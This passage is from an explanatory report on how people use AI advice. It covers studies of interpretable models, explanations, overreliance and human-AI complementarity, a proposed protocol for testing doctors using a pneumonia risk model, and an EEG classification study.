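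The participants were not estate agents, and they received a flat fee regardless of their accuracy. Professionals with more at stake might read a formula more critically. The researchers found the flaw by reading the formula. They saw the large weight on bathrooms, realised that it would misprice some apartments, and built their test around it. They were looking for a weakness in the model, while the participants were trying to price apartments. Similarly, the pneumonia team found the asthma rule while examining a model, not while treating a patient.

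### Professionals who argued with the formula

A visible calculation can also lead people to reject a model too often. *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance* (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022) describes a field experiment at a large fashion company where employees decide how many of each product to send to each shop. For half the decisions, employees got recommendations from a simple formula, a weighted average of the previous three weeks' sales. For the other half, the recommendations came from a hard-to-follow machine learning model that used 16 weeks of sales, along with promotions and holidays.

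When employees felt very uncertain about demand, they accepted fewer of the simple formula's recommendations. Their shops ran out of stock more often and sold less, according to Brown's *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms*. In interviews, employees described coming up with stories about how the formula had reached a surprising number, then overruling it. DeStefano and colleagues call this overconfident troubleshooting, because the employees thought they understood the causes of sales better than they did.

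This experiment involved real professionals and real sales, but it is a less clean test than the apartment experiments. The employees used two different models, although the researchers describe their performance as similar. The employees also knew that respected colleagues had helped develop and test the opaque model. The researchers think this reassurance explains part of the result, so a simple formula developed with the same colleagues might have fared better.

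Two other studies give no stronger evidence that a readable model by itself improves people's judgement. *On Interpretability and Overreliance* (Skirzynski, Glassman and Ustun, 2024) compared decisions made with an interpretable model and with a black box, controlling for people's prior beliefs. Interpretable models could lead to overreliance, which means following a model when it is wrong or more than the evidence justifies. The amount of overreliance varied between models that the researchers considered equally interpretable, so a team cannot predict it from the type of model alone. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025), people who saw charts of how much each input contributed to an interpretable model's prediction made slightly smaller errors but were not significantly more willing to use the model.

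### Explanations that raise agreement with right and wrong advice

Many more experiments have tested post-hoc explanations. In early results, people who received a model's advice with explanations were more accurate than people working alone. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) questioned this evidence in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* because, in the eight results they reviewed, the model alone was more accurate than the people it was helping.

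In one of these studies, people detected fake hotel reviews with 51% accuracy on their own and 75% with a model's help, but the model alone reached 87%. The apartment experiments showed the same pattern, with average errors of about $331,000 for people alone, $232,000 for people with a model and $200,000 for the model alone. When a model is much better than the people using it, anything that makes them agree with it more often will raise their accuracy, even if they have stopped thinking for themselves.

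Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the model were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school entrance test. Everyone who had help saw the model's answer and its confidence, which is its estimated probability of being right. Some also saw an explanation. For the reviews, a post-hoc method or one of the researchers highlighted the words that supported the model's answer. For the logic questions, a researcher wrote a short argument for the model's answer.

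On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the model 84%. When people saw the model's answer and confidence, they got 89% right, better than either alone, a result researchers call complementarity. When they also saw highlighted words, they got 88%. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy over showing the model's answer and confidence on any of the three tasks.

On the beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the model's answer made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The total scores didn't show this because the two effects offset each other. For example, the model was right on 42 of the 50 beer reviews and wrong on eight. If an explanation leads a person to one more correct decision among the 42 and one more mistake among the eight, their score stays the same.

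For example, a review might open with praise and end in disappointment. If the model wrongly answers "positive" and highlights the opening, a reader may never reach the end. Highlighting the evidence for both answers reduced this problem but lost some of the benefit when the model was right. Showing both sides only when the model was unsure made people follow it less in those cases but did not improve their overall accuracy.

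The book reviews were an exception. When the model was wrong, explanations of its answer raised accuracy by about five points. Most people could spot the model's errors on these reviews unaided, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that people learned to rely on the model less after seeing several obvious mistakes.

An accurate explanation of a bad calculation can be as persuasive as an inaccurate one. A pilot study used a logistic regression, with highlights drawn from the weights the model actually used. The explanations again helped slightly when the model was right and did harm when it was wrong. This makes it less likely that the fault lies in post-hoc methods, which can misdescribe what a model did.

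### When an answer is cheap to check

Fok and Weld (2023, *In Search of Verifiability*) argue that researchers have been using explanations for the wrong purpose. They think an explanation improves a decision only if it lets the person check the answer with less effort than working it out alone. Whether the explanation truthfully describes the model's reasoning hardly matters for a single decision.

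An explanation can help people catch an AI system's mistakes when it makes the answer easy to check. Finding a way through a large maze takes a long time, but anyone can follow a highlighted path and see whether it crosses a wall. Similarly, if an AI system answers that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights that statement in a trusted encyclopedia, the reader can quickly confirm it. But highlighting praise in a film review doesn't show that the review is positive overall, because the rest of it may contradict the praise.

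A model's weights are usually like the highlighted praise. Anyone can check the arithmetic that gives $1,516,000 for the apartment, but that doesn't show the apartment is worth that much. Many important predictions, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, can't be verified when they are made.

As evidence, Fok and Weld list 29 published results. In the five where the explanation made the answer easy to check, people and the AI system together did better than either alone. In 21 of the other 24, the combination did not beat the better of the two. In the remaining three it did, but giving people the answer without an explanation worked as well. The pattern is striking, but five cases are few, and Fok and Weld, who support the argument, decided which explanations were easy to check.

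Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) tested the idea in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* by varying how much effort it took to check an AI's advice. People had to say which of four exits a maze led to, with advice from a simulated AI that was right about 80% of the time. Some saw only the suggested exit, and others also saw a highlighted path to it. When the suggestion was wrong, the path always went through a wall.

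Showing people the path did not reduce overreliance in small and medium-sized mazes. In the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares, people shown the path accepted significantly fewer wrong suggestions and were more accurate. Checking the path was worthwhile there because the alternative was a long search. Written directions ("left, up, right" and so on) contained the same information as the picture, but people given them accepted about as many wrong suggestions as people given no explanation.

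In a further test, the path turned blue where it broke through a wall, and none of the 15 people in this group accepted a wrong suggestion. The group was small, but the result suggests that people reject advice when they can plainly see it is wrong.

Rewards mattered too. People accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them 50 cents than when it earned one cent. If the advice is wrong one time in five and a check always reveals the right exit, checking is worth

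$$0.2\times 50 = 10\text{ cents}$$

per maze on average with the large bonus, and a fifth of a cent with the small one. On this view overreliance is partly a sensible way to save effort. It also gives another reason for caution about the apartment experiments, where people earned nothing extra by looking closely.

The argument fits the email experiment, where seeing the model's concepts helped people reject its wrong answers. A reader can look for a concept such as "reply request" in the email itself, whereas looking at an apartment doesn't show whether a bathroom is worth $350,000.

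Inspecting a model can still reveal that its answer is unreliable, as it did with the asthma rule, even if it cannot show that the answer is right. Fok and Weld accept that such flaws exist but give two reasons why inspection rarely improves individual decisions. First, most wrong answers have plausible reasons behind them, so there is no flaw to see. Second, a flawed calculation can still give the right answer. The pneumonia model might subtract points for asthma and still correctly rate a patient as high-risk because of very low blood pressure. A doctor would then be wrong to reject the prediction because of the asthma term.

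They also say that explanations may be more useful for debugging and auditing a model than for deciding cases. This fits the results people got by editing models before use. But the argument covers only part of how a doctor uses a risk score. Even when nobody can check the answer, a visible calculation can help a doctor avoid counting a new fact twice.

### The average over 106 experiments

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each had measured how well people did alone, how well the AI system did alone, and how well they did together. Because some experiments counted correct answers and others measured errors or quality, the researchers converted the 370 results to a common scale, Hedges' $g$:

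$$g \approx \frac{\text{average score together}-\text{average score of the better one alone}}{\text{standard deviation of the scores}}.$$

The full formula includes a small correction for experiments with few participants. If people's accuracy in a task has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a $g$ of 0.5 means the combination scored 5 percentage points higher than the better of the two alone.

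The average was −0.23, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07. In the same example, the combination would score about two points lower than whichever was better alone. The combination did much better than people alone, with a $g$ of 0.64. People usually gained from the advice, but not enough to justify keeping both if accuracy was the only aim.

Explanations made no significant difference to these results, and neither did the participants' expertise or whether the AI system showed its confidence. The analysis did not compare inspectable models with post-hoc explanations, but Fok and Weld note that the experiments that did, including the one on apartments, found no significant difference in performance.

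What mattered most was who was better to begin with. When people were better than the AI system, the combination beat both, with a $g$ of 0.46. When the AI system was better, the combination did worse than the system alone, with a $g$ of −0.54. One team of researchers had used the same design for several tasks, which makes the contrast clear:

| Task | People alone | AI system alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
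| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust advice about it. This is a problem for many uses of inspectable models. In most comparisons of clinicians with formulas, the formula was as good or better, so clinicians at a hospital that adopts a risk score may often judge poorly when to trust it, like the people reading hotel reviews.

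The results vary enormously around the average of −0.23. About 98% of this variation reflects real differences between experiments rather than chance variation from small samples. The average is therefore a poor guide to what to expect from any particular hospital or model.

More recent studies with experts also have mixed results. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), experienced tutors and novices judged whether a tutor had praised a student appropriately. The two groups behaved differently, but people working with the AI system did not achieve complementarity. By contrast, *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) reports that explanations improved performance.

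### Whether feedback changes the result

The people in most of these experiments had little chance to learn when the AI system was reliable. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reviews how the studies in the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis were set up. Typically, a person made about 30 decisions in one session, without practice, and was not told which were right. Only ten papers included experiments that gave people the correct answer as they went along.

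The researchers then estimated $g$ separately for results with and without this feedback. Each interval has a 95% chance of containing the true average, if their statistical model is right.

| What people received | Results | $g$ | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback, all studies | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Feedback, all studies | 98 | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| Explanations without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
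| Explanations with feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

The clearest result is the estimate of −0.31 for explanations without feedback, because its whole interval lies below zero. With feedback, the estimate is positive, but its interval includes both a small loss and a moderate benefit. The estimated difference between the two is 0.60, with an interval from 0 to 0.94. Without explanations, feedback seemed to make little difference. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help mainly when people can learn from experience how far to trust the AI system.

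That hypothesis is reasonable, but the evidence for it is thin. None of the 74 papers reports an experiment that gave feedback to some people and withheld it from others. The comparison is therefore between studies that also differed in their tasks, participants and AI systems. The researchers repeated the analysis, adjusting for each of the other factors in the meta-analysis one at a time, and the direction of the result stayed the same. They could not adjust for unrecorded differences, and they call for experiments that vary feedback directly.

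The 24 positive-looking results also come from only four papers, including the study by Bansal and colleagues. Participants in that study learned whether they were right after every item. With explanations, they did better than either people or the model alone, but the study's own comparison found that they did just as well without explanations. The reanalysis still counts the study as a success for explanations with feedback, because $g$ measures how well the combination of person and model did, not how much the explanation contributed.

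At least one newer experiment, reported in *Will We Trust What We Don't Understand?*, varied both interpretability and outcome feedback. Outcome feedback had the larger and more reliable effect on people's trust in an AI system, but more trust is useful only if people place it in the right answers.

What people learn from feedback also depends on which cases they see. In the first two apartment experiments, people saw the true prices of ten ordinary apartments before the test. The model did well on these, so people learned that it was generally reliable, but nothing about apartments with three bathrooms. Rare, decisive facts pose the same problem, because a doctor may go years without seeing the same one twice.

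Feedback could make people worse at catching mistakes when the outcomes are misleading. A doctor who received feedback on the pneumonia patients would have repeatedly seen asthmatics recover after intensive care. Each recovery would have seemed to confirm the model's low estimate of their risk, so a doctor who at first doubted the estimate might have learned to trust it.

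## Testing the person and the model together

Most experiments on how people use a model's advice have tested people who would never use it in their work. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies that measured whether people followed good advice and rejected bad advice. Twenty relied on lay people or online workers, and seven only simulated the AI system. A hospital cannot tell from such results how its doctors will use its risk score, so it should test this before the score affects any patients.

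### The procedure

In this example, doctors will use an inspectable pneumonia model to decide whether to admit patients or send them home.

1. Fix the decision and the cost of each error. Here, sending home a patient who does badly counts as five unnecessary admissions.
2. Recruit the doctors who will use the model, and give them as much time per case as they have on a normal shift.
3. Divide them at random into three groups. One works alone, one sees the model's answer, and one sees the answer and the calculation. Run the model alone on the same cases.
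4. Include cases that the model gets wrong because it lacks a fact, a relation between inputs, or knowledge of how the data came about.
5. Let everyone practise on enough cases, with the right answers, to learn how reliable the model is. Use new cases for the test.
6. Before looking at the results, write down which ones would stop the hospital from using the model.

Without the doctors who work alone, the team cannot tell whether the model's errors mislead people or the cases are hard. In an experiment from *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, people classified images of dark and light cells. On the images where a simulated AI system gave wrong advice, people who saw the advice made errors about a third of the time, compared with 4% for people who did not.

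Running the model alone shows how much of its accuracy people fail to use. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a trial in which GPT-4 alone scored 92% on diagnostic problems, while doctors scored 76% with its help and 74% without it. Comparing only the doctors' two scores would make the model look nearly useless.

The difference between the two groups that see the model's answer is the effect of showing the calculation. Some of that effect may not come from the calculation's content. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) reanalysed an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews. Highlighting the words that influenced the model's answer raised people's accuracy by 10 percentage points, but highlighting random words raised it by 7. In a simulated test, a hospital could measure this by adding a group that sees meaningless weights.

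The errors need some preparation, especially those that come from misleading records.

| What the model lacks | Example of a test case | Where the right answer comes from |
|---|---|---|
| A fact about the case | The notes say the patient fainted twice today, but the model has no input for this | The patient's outcome, or a panel of experts |
| How inputs bear on one another | A 25-year-old with cancer, when the model adds the same points for cancer at every age | Outcomes of similar patients, if there are enough |
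| How the data came about | An asthmatic whom the model rates as low-risk | Experts, or hospitals that treated asthmatics differently |

The team should report the results for each row separately, because showing the calculation could help doctors notice the asthma problem but also distract them from the fainting. The doctors also need the full notes or access to the patient, because they cannot add a fact that the experiment has removed.

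### What to measure

Let $h_i$ be the score person $i$ gets alone, $t_i$ the score the same person gets with the model, and $m$ the model's own score. A bar means an average over people. Complementarity for the group and for one person are then

$$\bar t-\max(\bar h,\,m)\qquad\text{and}\qquad t_i-\max(h_i,\,m).$$

A group can show complementarity even if no individual does, as Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Agents for Inventory Control*. Suppose the model scores 80. Half the doctors score 70 alone and 80 with the model, because they copy it. The other half ignore the model and score 90 either way. The doctors average 85 with the model, compared with 80 for the doctors alone and 80 for the model alone. But no individual doctor using the model beats both their own score alone and the model's. A hospital could get the same result by letting the stronger doctors work alone and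 giving the other cases to the model.

Nobody can judge the same case afresh both with and without the model, so a test usually cannot measure $t_i-\max(h_i,m)$ directly. Baek and colleagues prove that it can still give a minimum for the share of people who benefit. Let $F_a(s)$ be the share of people for whom $\max(h_i,m)$ is at most $s$, and $F_t(s)$ the share who score at most $s$ with the model. Then

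$$\text{share who benefit}\;\ge\;\max_s\,\big[F_a(s)-F_t(s)\big].$$

For example, suppose that for 70% of people the better of their own score and the model's is 85 or less, but only 40% score 85 or less when they use the model. Then at least 30% must have scored above 85 with the model when neither they nor the model did so alone.

They applied this to a classroom experiment in which 69 participants decided how much stock to order in three simulated shops. Participants advised by a language model did about 10% better than the model alone or people without it, whichever did better. The estimated minimum share who benefited was 60% in one shop, 30% in another and 36% in the third. The two lower figures are weak evidence because only about 23 people played each shop in each condition, and the largest gap between two samples of that size can average 16 points when there is no real difference.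 The published confidence intervals exclude zero, but they would nearly always do so because the largest gap can never be negative.

The next measure is accuracy when the model is right, $a_R$, and when it is wrong, $a_W$. If the model is right in a share $q$ of cases, overall accuracy is

$$q\,a_R+(1-q)\,a_W.$$

With $q=0.9$, a rise of two points in $a_R$ cancels a fall of 18 points in $a_W$.

Many recent studies ask people for an answer before and after they see the model's advice. Researchers then count how often people switch when they were wrong and the model was right, and how often they keep their answer when they were right and the model was wrong. Raees and Papangelis show that these counts leave out cases where both were wrong at first. This gap is serious for inspectable models, because a doctor may at first agree with the model that an asthmatic is at low risk, then see that it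 subtracts points for asthma and change the decision. A hospital testing a model should ask for a first answer only if it will also do so in practice, because committing to an answer changes how people use the model.

The measure that should decide the matter is harm. With the costs from step 1, it is

$$\text{harm per case}=\frac{5\times\text{missed cases}+1\times\text{unnecessary admissions}}{\text{number of cases}}.$$

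A test usually contains a higher proportion of model errors than real life, so the team has to reweight the result. Suppose the harm per case is as follows.

| | Model right | Model wrong | Average in a test with 20% errors | Average in practice with 5% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.28 | 0.145 |
| Answer and calculation | 0.12 | 0.80 | 0.256 | 0.154 |

The calculation helps people catch errors and reduces harm in the test, but in practice it would slightly increase harm because doctors would more often reject correct answers.

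### How many cases the test needs

Suppose doctors who see only the answer catch 55% of the model's errors, and the hospital wants to know whether showing the calculation raises this to 65%. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group must judge about

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[0.55\times0.45+0.65\times0.35\big]}{(0.65-0.55)^2}\approx 373$$

cases in which the model is wrong. If each doctor sees two such cases, that means at least 187 doctors per group.

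The team needs more answers than this, because some doctors catch more errors than others, so answers from the same doctor are correlated. If that correlation is $\rho$ and each doctor sees $k$ errors, the team should multiply $n$ by $1+(k-1)\rho$. With $\rho=0.2$, it needs 224 doctors per group if each sees two errors, or 105 if each sees ten. To compare the groups separately on missing facts, relations between inputs and misleading records, it needs the full number of answers for each type.

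Few hospitals have so many doctors. A design that needs fewer doctors has each one judge some cases with the calculation and others without it, so that differences between doctors cancel out. The number of error cases per condition then falls to about $373\times(1-0.2)\approx298$, or 30 doctors with ten errors in each condition. But doctors who have read the weights will remember them when they later see only the answer. The team can reduce this problem by using two different models and choosing at random which one each doctor sees with its calculation.

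### How well an ideal user could do

If doctors do badly with the model, they may have lacked the information to do better or misused what they had. One way to find out which is to work out how well an ideal user would have done with the same information.

In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) imagine a user who sees the case, the person's answer and the model's answer, and chooses between them. This user knows how often the person and the model are each right in each type of case.

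Suppose doctors and the model agree on 80 of 100 cases, and are right in 70 of them. They disagree on the other 20. In ten of these the patient's notes are routine, and the model is right nine times. In the other ten the notes mention something unusual, and the doctor is right seven times. An ideal user would follow the model in the routine cases and the doctor in the unusual ones. The real doctors follow the model in 15 of the 20 disagreements and get 13 of the 20 right.

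| | Correct out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Always following the model, the better of the two alone ($R_0$) | 82 |
| Real doctors with the model ($B$) | 83 |
| Ideal user who must follow the model in 15 disagreements ($R_m$) | 84 |
| Ideal user ($R$) | 86 |

The doctors achieve complementarity, but only one of the four extra correct answers that were possible. The remaining loss has two parts:

$$\frac{R-R_m}{R-R_0}=\frac{2}{4},\qquad \frac{R_m-B}{R-R_0}=\frac{1}{4}.$$

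The doctors lose half of the possible gain (two correct answers) by following the model too often, and another quarter (one correct answer) by following it in the wrong cases. Telling them to be more sceptical addresses the first loss, but recovering the second requires showing them which cases the model tends to get wrong.

The 2024 team reanalysed the law school questions from the study by Bansal and colleagues and found that people followed the AI system somewhat too often, but that this reduced their performance only slightly. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. In the experiment on fake hotel reviews, even an ideal user would barely have beaten the model alone, so no display could have produced much complementarity.

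A related calculation shows which information people leave unused. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, ask how much better an ideal user could do with people's decisions $D$ and some further information $V$ than with the decisions alone:

$$R(D\cup V)-R(D).$$

Suppose $V$ is the patient's breathing rate. If the difference is large, doctors are not making full use of the breathing rate, and a better display or training might help. If the difference is near zero, breathing rate doesn't matter for this decision, or the doctors have already taken it into account. If even an ideal user would do badly with everything on the screen, the screen lacks necessary information, and the team needs another input or source of facts.

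A team can do part of this before recruiting a full sample. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo and colleagues recommend first checking whether the available information could improve decisions at all, then testing a few people without explanations to see which information they already use. They say these checks would have predicted the failure of explanations in the study of beer and book reviews.

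They also prove that an explanation computed from the inputs and the answer cannot help an ideal user who already has both. Showing a model's calculation therefore helps only because real people cannot work everything out from the inputs.

The ideal user relies on recorded outcomes, as a test set does, so a doctor who saw the asthma weight and admitted the patient would count as having misused the information. For such cases, the team has to compare the doctors' decisions with the experts' answers instead.

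To conclude that people reasoned badly, researchers must also have given them enough information to reason well. In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) looked at 39 studies that found fault with people's AI-assisted decisions. Only ten had given participants enough information to work out the best decision. In the pneumonia test, doctors would need to know how harmful each kind of error is, how many patients do badly, and how often the model is wrong.

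Even with that information, a doctor can start from a wrong idea of how common bad outcomes are, misread the display, adjust the risk by the wrong amount, or choose the wrong action for the risk. Asking for a probability $p$ as well as a decision helps separate the last mistake from the others. The usual score for the probability is the squared error $(p-y)^2$, where $y$ is 1 if the patient does badly and 0 if not. A doctor who believes the risk is 30% gets the best expected score by answering 30%.

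This standard is hard to meet for broken-leg cases, because nobody can tell doctors in advance how much every rare fact matters. A hospital that only wants to know which arrangement does less harm doesn't need to meet this standard.

### Results that mislead

Ratings of trust do not show whether people rely on a model in the right cases. Raees and Papangelis note that people may greatly trust a system because it tends to agree with them. Asking people to predict the model's answer is also a poor test. In the apartment experiments, the group that predicted the model's answers best corrected its worst error less than other groups did.

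Frequent planted errors may also make doctors check the model more carefully than they would at work. According to a study that *Check the box!* cites, people who met errors in training checked a system's advice more carefully afterwards. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* warns that highly accurate systems make people less likely to notice a failure. If the model is wrong in 20% of test cases and 5% of real ones, doctors will probably catch a larger share of its errors in the test than at work. Reweighting cannot correct for this, because it changes how much each error counts but not how closely the doctors were looking. The safest remedy is to plant errors about as often as they really occur, although at 5% a doctor has to judge 40 cases to see two errors.

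### Missing outcomes

In a trial with real decisions, the decision can determine which outcomes anyone sees. If a judge keeps someone in jail, nobody learns whether that person would have committed a crime if released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, and *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that it affects many decisions to screen people in or out. Medicine has a similar problem called verification bias. Doctors order a definitive test for only some patients, and *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) explains that a model's accuracy on those patients may therefore not hold for the rest.

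*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) shows that a randomized trial can avoid much of this problem. Suppose judges decide 2,000 cases and see a risk score in 1,000 of them, chosen at random.

| | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| Released, then committed a crime (misses) | 100 | 80 |
| Released, no crime (correct releases) | 600 | 570 |
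| Not released | 300 | 350 |

Nobody knows how many of the people in the last row would have stayed out of trouble. But let $N$ be the number in each group who would commit no crime if released. Random assignment makes $N$ about the same in both groups, and

$$\text{false alarms}=N-\text{correct releases}.$$

There are $N-600$ false alarms without the score and $N-570$ with it, so the score causes 30 more, whatever $N$ is. It also prevents 20 misses. If a miss is five times as bad as a false alarm, the score reduces harm by the equivalent of $5\times20-30=70$ false alarms.

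The method assumes that the score affects outcomes only through the decision. In a hospital, this assumption fails if a high score also leads nurses to watch the patient more closely. For the model alone, the method gives a range instead of a single figure, because judges detained some people whom the model would have released, and nobody knows what those people would have done if released. In the team's trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, such cases made up 9% of the hearings in which the judge did not have the score.

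Random assignment is sometimes not enough. After a cardiac arrest, doctors' treatment decisions determine which patients get the chance to show whether they would recover. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) uses experts' judgements of what would have happened if doctors had decided differently. The pneumonia team would need similar judgements for asthmatics, although experts can share the mistaken beliefs that shaped the original decisions.

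### Is complementarity the right goal?

Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) argue in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* that complementarity should not be the standard for success, though researchers often treat it that way. They say it lacks a clear theoretical basis, and that a team can only calculate it afterwards, so a doctor cannot use it to decide whether to follow the model for the next patient. It is also relative, so an unskilled person and an inaccurate model can achieve it by doing slightly better together than either does alone, while a person working with a perfect model never can. An average gain may also hide worse results for one group of patients.

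Their other objection is that complementarity ignores the size of the gain and what it costs. They give the example of a forensic examiner who compares voices with the help of a reliable program. The two nearly always agree, so further checking adds little accuracy, but it takes scarce time and delays trials. They propose subtracting the cost:

$$\text{net gain}=\Delta-\lambda c.$$

Here $\Delta$ is the reduction in error compared with the better of the person and the model working alone, $c$ is the time or other resources that working together takes, and $\lambda$ is the least improvement the institution demands per unit of $c$. Suppose reading the calculation takes three minutes and cuts the error rate by two percentage points. If the hospital demands at least one point per minute, the net gain is $2-3=-1$, so the doctors' time is better spent elsewhere.

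They would keep complementarity as one piece of evidence that people and a model form a reliable process, alongside evidence such as training, validation and monitoring. Patients and regulators could then rely on the process's results even where it doesn't beat the model alone.

The criticism is persuasive against making complementarity a legal requirement, which would reward tiny gains over poor alternatives, but less so against measuring it at all. A hospital that pays doctors to check a model needs to know whether they reduce harm, and only a comparison with the model alone can show that. The proposed list of evidence also has no fixed weights, so two hospitals could look at the same results and disagree about whether the process is reliable. Comparing the process with each alternative on harm and time is simpler and answers most of the objections.

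### When to stop, and what to watch afterwards

A hospital should not introduce the model in its planned form if the test shows any of the following:

- Doctors with the model cause more weighted harm than the better of the doctors alone and the model alone.
- Doctors who see the calculation do more harm than those who see only the answer. The hospital should then hide the calculation during decisions and keep it for auditing.
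- Doctors rarely catch errors that come from misleading records. The team should repair the model instead of relying on overrides.
- Harm rises for an identifiable group of patients, even if the average falls.
- The benefit disappears when doctors have only as much time as on a normal shift.

A result too uncertain to rule these out calls for a larger test, since failing to find harm in 20 doctors says little.

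Once the model is in use, the hospital should record the model's answer, the doctor's decision, the reason for any override and the outcome. A fall in overrides may mean that the model has improved or that doctors have stopped checking it. Planting a few errors in training sessions can help the hospital tell which.

The model itself also needs monitoring. Sánchez describes a sepsis model already in use that had an AUC of only 0.63 when outside researchers tested it. Routine use had not revealed the problem. Doctors see one patient at a time, so they can easily miss a fault that shows up only across hundreds of patients.

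Doctors' own skills may change too. In one study that Sánchez reviews, doctors working without AI found a precancerous growth in 28.4% of colonoscopies before they began using AI routinely, and in 22.4% afterwards. The study only compared these two periods, so something else may have caused the drop. If doctors regularly judge some cases before seeing the model's answer, the hospital can track their unaided accuracy and check whether they still have knowledge that the model lacks.

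Ferrario and colleagues recommend repeating the validation when the model changes. The hospital should also repeat it when treatment changes, for example if asthmatics with pneumonia no longer go straight to intensive care.

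## Joint use in hospitals, courts and child protection

Researchers have studied how doctors, social workers and judges use models' advice, sometimes in decisions about real people. These studies are better evidence than experiments with online volunteers, but none compares professionals who could see an inspectable model's calculation with professionals who saw only its answer. Most of the professionals saw only a score or recommendation, so the studies mainly show what they can add from their own knowledge.

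### Brain recordings and their closest matches

Intensive care units record the brain waves of patients who may be having seizures, because each further hour of seizures raises the risk of disability or death. The recordings (EEGs) are hard to read, and pairs of trained raters agreed on a label only 52% of the time. Barnett, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Clinician Performance in Classifying EEG Patterns on the Ictal–Interictal Injury Continuum*, describe a network that sorts 50-second recordings into seizures, four seizure-like patterns and "other". Rudin is one of the researchers, and the network resembles the one that identifies birds by comparing parts of photographs, except that it compares whole recordings:

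1. It turns the new recording into a list of 1,275 numbers, which together describe a direction in a space with that many dimensions.
2. It measures the angle between this direction and the direction of each of 45 stored recordings from real patients. The similarity is the cosine of the angle, which is 1 for two recordings that the network treats as identical and 0 for two that it treats as unrelated.
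3. For each class, it adds up the weighted similarities, as the bird network does. A stored recording can count for or against a class.
4. It converts the six scores into probabilities.

Thirty of the stored recordings are typical of one class. The other 15 lie between two classes, because many real patterns are partly like a seizure and partly like something milder.

In one published example, the network's output was "periodic discharges on one side of the brain". The three stored recordings displayed contributed to that output as follows:

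| Similarity | Weight | Adds to score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.911 | 0.430 | 0.392 |
| 0.900 | 0.371 | 0.334 |
| 0.760 | 0.548 | 0.417 |

The least similar of the three recordings counted most because it had the largest weight. A clinician can check this arithmetic and compare the recordings by eye. But an ordinary network produces the 1,275 numbers, so the clinician has to guess whether two recordings matched because of the height of the waves, their spacing or something irrelevant. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that only the final steps are interpretable.

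The inspectable network had an average AUC of 0.91, compared with 0.89 for the black box it was based on. Part of that lead may come from its longer input, since the black box was built for 10-second recordings. The lead is also uncertain, because when the researchers repeatedly resampled the data by patient, the inspectable network scored higher in only 77% of the samples. Still, the result suggests that making the network's last steps readable reduced its accuracy little or not at all.

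Eight people completed the user study, including a nurse, an EEG technician and doctors from several specialties. None was an EEG expert. Each classified the same 100 recordings twice, two weeks apart, once with help and once without, in random order. The help was a bar chart of the network's predictions and one similar stored recording. They did not see the weights or the other matches. They also had the new recording and some basic training material, but no patient to examine.

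Average accuracy rose from 47% to 71%, and all eight people improved. Practice explains little of the gain. *Improving Clinician Performance in Classification of EEG Patterns on the Ictal-Interictal-Injury Continuum* (2022), an earlier version of the paper, lists each person's results. The five who worked without help first scored an average of 27 points higher with help, and the three who had help first scored an average of 20 points higher with it. If practice raised everyone's accuracy by the same amount, it added three or four points and the help added 23 or 24.

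It is much less clear that the inspectable design produced the gain. No group saw the black box's answers, or this network's answers without the matching recording, so the bar chart alone could account for the whole improvement. Barnett and colleagues also did not report accuracy separately for recordings the network got wrong, so the results do not show whether people resisted its errors.

That calls for some caution. Agreement between users rose from 47% to 62%, but this could be because they became more accurate or because they copied the same mistakes. Users still missed 35% of the seizures, down from 55%. Because the researchers chose recordings on which experts largely agreed, the network probably made fewer errors in the study than it would on a ward.

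A later review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, describes an experiment that did separate the effect of a model's answer from the effect of its explanation, which was post-hoc. Thirty-five neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans unaided, then with the model's answer, then with highlighted pixels as well. Their accuracy was 82.5%, 87.7% and 88.5%, and the last increase was not significant. If stored recordings work the same way as highlighted pixels, most of the gain in the EEG study came from the network's answer. But stored recordings may work better, because a clinician can compare two recordings more easily than interpret a patch of highlighted pixels.

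### Chest X-rays and a biased model

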